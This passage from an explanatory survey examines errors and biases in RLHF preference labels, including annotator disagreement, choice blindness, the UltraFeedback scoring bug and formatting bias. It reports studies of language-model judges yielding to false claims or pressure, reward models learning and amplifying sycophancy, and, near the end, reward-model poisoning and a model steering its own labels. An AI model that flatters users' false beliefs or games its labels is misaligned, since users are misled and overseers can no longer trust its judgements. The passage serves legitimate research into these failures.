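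Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of human preferences. These figures probably overstate the errors, because the program examined responses one at a time, and a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each response, the program flagged only 6%.

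Human labels can be wrong more often than random labels, at least outside language. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the programmed reward in two robot-control datasets and found that they conflicted in 60% and 55% of cases. People may have been judging something other than what the programmed reward measured, but a reward model trained on such labels would tend to rank behavior in the opposite order from that reward.

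### When disagreement is a difference of taste

The conversion from agreement to error counts every difference of taste as a mistake. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, two randomly chosen people comparing a detailed answer with a short one will agree only 52% of the time. The conversion would give an error rate of 40%, although nobody has made a mistake. A reward model that learned the majority's taste would satisfy 60% of users, compared with 50% for a random pick.

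In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed, and found that a single disagreement could have several causes.

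| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last cause clearly involves mistakes, because some annotators may overlook a false statement that others notice. But annotators can also notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. Most of the disagreement in these datasets is therefore poor evidence that labels are wrong.

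Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one public model gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 76%. BoN with such a model consistently selects responses that suit one taste, and whether that counts as a gain depends on whose judgement supplies the gold reward.

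An annotator may also have no settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one person had rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a second dataset, annotators rated the harm of requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

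The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

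### People who missed a swapped choice

Wu's study tested whether 50 annotators would notice if their choice was switched. They saw two responses side by side and picked the better one. On some trials, they then saw a single response, labelled as the one they had picked, and had to explain their choice. On four of each annotator's 20 trials, this response was the one they had rejected.

Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Wu took the design from earlier experiments on "choice blindness", in which people failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the photograph of the face they had chosen.

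The written explanations make the result look less dramatic. In 42 of the 200 cases, participants justified the swapped response using details found only in it. In 69 cases, they described the response they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response. Many participants may therefore have remembered their choice without noticing or mentioning the swap.

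The responses were swapped after people had chosen, so the study shows that people miss swaps, not that 91% of labels are wrong. An ordinary annotation platform records each choice when it is made and has no reason to change it afterwards. The finding matters more for quality control, because if a software fault did swap the two responses, asking annotators to explain their recorded choices would probably not reveal it.

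### Language models as judges

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem, though Wu's tests of fifteen models provide little evidence of how often their labels are wrong. Each model chose between the responses in 200 pairs and gave its reasons. A follow-up message then calmly stated that the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

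Many models could detect the false statement because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a choice, four models accepted the statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still detected the false statement almost every time, which suggests that they could compare the responses again without their earlier reasoning.

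Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another test, the follow-up message stated the model's choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models that took this test in its intended form. Neither test measures the error rate of labels from a normal labelling run, where the model gives one judgement without a follow-up.

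Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference differed from the human label. Wu calls these preferences weak but didn't measure the models' confidence, so the result doesn't establish that close pairs are the most prone to this kind of error.

### The scoring bug in UltraFeedback

A fault in AI-generated labels was found in 2023. GPT-4 had rated the responses in UltraFeedback on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had also written a critique of each response with an overall score. *Introducing Notus* explains that the developers of Zephyr, an open chatbot model, used the overall score to choose the preferred responses.

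Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted these responses by score and found bad ones at the top. GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative, but their scores were usually the maximum of 10. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the bug affected roughly 3% of them at most. Still, the errors were damaging because a bad response with a score of 10 would usually enter the training data as the preferred one.

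Wu writes that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Argilla instead attributes that figure to switching from the overall score to the average of the separate ratings, which chose a different response in about 50% of cases. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so even two unrelated rules would choose different ones only 75% of the time. The 50% is therefore not a flip rate, and most of it can't come from the bug.

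Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, using the same starting network and recipe as Zephyr. Notus scored 91.4% on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr, and 7.30 on another benchmark, MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr. Changing half of the preferred responses made little difference to these scores, possibly because many of the replaced responses were nearly as good as the new ones.

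Some of UltraFeedback's labels also depend on a choice of values. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single label has to favour one or the other.

### Errors that annotators share

Agreement figures don't capture errors that annotators share. If everyone prefers a long but wrong answer in a fifth of the pairs, annotators agree on all of those pairs and the formula counts none of them as errors. As with other patterned errors, more labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake, and held-out labels wouldn't reveal it.

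The number of independent annotators therefore matters. When Anthropic's researchers reviewed the crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so one worker's habit could affect thousands of labels.

A preference for long or formatted responses is a common example of a shared taste. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed almost 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena. The preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and 39% of the preferred responses contained a list, compared with 32% of the rejected ones. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers also made pairs that were identical except for one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with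 emojis 86.8% of the time. When language models share such tastes, high agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy.

A reward model can learn a consistent bias from very few labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed responses containing lists from a training set, then added pairs in which the version with a list was always labeled as better. When these pairs made up just 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%. Randomly flipping 0.7% of the labels would shrink small margins by only about 1.4% and leave their direction unchanged. The added pairs probably have such a strong effect because they all favor lists and little else in the data contradicts them.

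Flattery can enter the reward in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief that some responses agree with and others correct. Let P be the probability that annotators prefer a given agreeing response to a given correcting one. With unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average score of the agreeing responses exceeds that of the correcting ones by the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs.

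If annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair, its score is 0.41 higher than the other response's. Collecting more labels measures this gap more precisely but doesn't reduce it. The gap also depends on how strong the preferences are. If the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and only 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall, but its average score is about 0.09 lower than the other response's.

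Best-of-N then amplifies the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of agreeing responses changes by

N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where A is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one, U is the response's position in the proxy's ranking, and Cov is their covariance among the base policy's responses. At N = 2, this reduces to the formula given earlier for the change in accuracy. If 30% of the base policy's responses agree with the false belief, and an agreeing response outscores a correcting one 60% of the time, the share rises to 34% at N = 2. With normally distributed scores of equal spread in both groups, it would reach about 49% at N = 64.

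To see how common such a bias is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, BoN made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and less common on the remaining majority. The experiment tested finished reward models, so it can't show how much of the bias came from annotators rather than training.

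Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the false belief. No one has yet tested this. Anthropic's crowdworkers both wrote the prompts and labeled the responses when they created HH-RLHF. Having someone else label the responses might reduce the bias, though an independent annotator could hold the same belief or prefer a supportive tone.

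An attacker could poison a reward model by exploiting its sensitivity to small amounts of consistently biased data. *Alignment Tampering* shows that the language model that writes the responses can also influence the labels. When annotators choose its biased responses for their quality, the reward model learns to favour the bias as well.
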